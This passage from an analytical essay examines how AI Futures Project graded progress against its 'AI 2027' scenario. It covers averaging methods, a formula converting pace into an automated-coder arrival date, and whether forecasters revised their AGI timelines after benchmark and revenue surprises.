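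Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category, which gave results between 58% and 66%, and settled on an overall pace of about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 concern computing power, and they are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of it than how much there will be. Their reasoning is sensible, but the choice noticeably changes the resulting date.

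The lowest score was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmarks and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had the speed-up growing from 1.25x to 1.50x in a year, and that the authors now think it grew from 1.05x to 1.30x. The speed-up gained 0.25, as predicted, but it ended only 0.05 above the scenario's starting point, which is a fifth of the predicted gain. The low score can therefore reflect a mistaken starting point rather than slow growth. The forecast was still wrong, because AI was contributing less than the authors had thought.

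### The higher pace of August 2026

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Revenue is one reason to think actual progress had moved somewhat closer to the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the largest AI company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The two estimates aren't fully comparable because AI Futures Project also changed what it counted. It dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was disappointing. It also began grading the research speed-up from public models separately from the speed-up from internal models.

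The largest miss in August was on public attention to AI, which the authors had expected to grow much more. In AI Futures Project's discussion with readers, one author accepts that they perhaps should have left this measure out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have given a higher pace and an earlier date. The argument is correct, but the authors made it only after seeing the result, and that author might not have looked as hard for a reason to exclude a measure that was ahead of schedule.

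Some events in the scenario can't be scored by pace of progress. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The leading company is also three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February 2026 the authors estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. They judged that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the scenario's six months.

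### Turning pace into a date

AI Futures Project gives its formula in a footnote. It starts the clock in April 2025, or 2025.25, and places the scenario's AC at the beginning of 2027. At a pace of p, the 1.75 years between those dates take 1.75 / p years, so the AC arrives at

2025.25 + 1.75 / p.

| Pace | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 |
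| 90% | March 2027 |

The project rounds the 75% date to mid-2027 and the 60% date to early 2028. Starting from March 2027, when the scenario's superhuman coder arrives, would move the 75% date about three months later. The project's earlier starting point is reasonable because an automated coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder.

The formula assumes that the future pace will equal the past one. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 16 and a half months up to mid-August 2026 covered about twelve months of the scenario, leaving a little under nine before the AC. The AC would arrive in May 2027 if events moved at the scenario's full speed from then on, or in January 2028 at half speed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower future growth in training compute and staff, which moved the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The August formula doesn't include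 this adjustment, so by their earlier reasoning its dates are probably somewhat too early.

A more important assumption is that the scenario is right about what happens between the observed events and the AC. A second scenario could be identical to *AI 2027* until the end of 2026 but have the AC arrive at the start of 2032. Every measurement made so far would give both scenarios the same pace. At a pace of 75%, the formula would put the AC in August 2027 for *AI 2027* and in spring 2034 for the second scenario. The grading measures only how fast AI is moving through the early part of a scenario, so it can't test whether the later part will follow as described.

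The commenter on Second Thoughts similarly objected that good benchmark scores don't imply that AI will soon take over most office work. The blog's author went further and claimed that fast and slow views of AI lead to much the same predictions until a very capable AI arrives. Lifland disagreed. He expects useful evidence before then but worries that people won't revise their views because none of it will be obvious proof.

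### Whether a benchmark surprise should move an AGI date

How far someone should revise depends on why their date was late. Consider two forecasters who each gave fast benchmark progress a 30% chance in early 2025 (again with invented numbers):

| Forecaster | AGI by 2035 if progress is fast | AGI by 2035 if it is slow | Forecast in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AI to improve slowly | 60% | 15% | 28.5% |
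| Thought benchmarks meant little | 30% | 25% | 26.5% |

The two forecasters were equally wrong about benchmarks and had nearly the same forecast for AGI. After fast progress, the first should roughly double her forecast, to 60%, while the second should move only from 26.5% to 30%. Epoch AI gives a real example of this disagreement. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, and he and Lifland differ mainly over how strongly benchmark results indicate progress towards it.

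The second forecaster's position is harder to maintain when real-world measures also exceed expectations. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue doesn't fit this description, because even the AI Digest's respondents, who expected very fast progress, underestimated it. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, so high revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a high test score.

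But customers can pay a great deal for a tool that helps their staff without replacing anyone. Second Thoughts describes AI revenue as extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest. Revenue should therefore move AGI forecasts earlier, but by less than if AI had begun to do whole jobs without supervision.

Participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so it doesn't settle whose long-range forecasts to trust. The correlations are for risk, not AGI dates, and they use all the short-run questions, including the ones about hydrogen. It would be more relevant to compare participants' accuracy on the AI questions alone with their AGI dates. The tournament will provide another test in 2030, when the first part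 of its question about Nick Bostrom and AGI resolves.

### Whether those who missed have revised

LEAP's superforecasters and experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, but they may not have corrected the habit that led to the tournament's errors. The institute published those errors in September 2025. The median expert's December forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro proved too low within weeks, and the panel's time-horizon forecasts the following spring still implied the slow growth of earlier years.

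A single acceleration in AI could have caused all three misses, and they come from only partly different people. Their shared direction is therefore a weaker warning sign than it would be if they were independent. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, but some of those later forecasts can't be scored yet. There is no newer round of AI Impacts' survey to compare with the researchers' earlier forecasts.

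The response to grading is best documented for *AI 2027*. In February 2026 the adjusted pace method put full coding automation in mid-2028, while Kokotajlo's stated median was still 2029. Two months later he moved his median to mid-2028, but he also had other reasons, so the grading may not have caused the change. Lifland, who had done the same grading, moved his median only to mid-2030.
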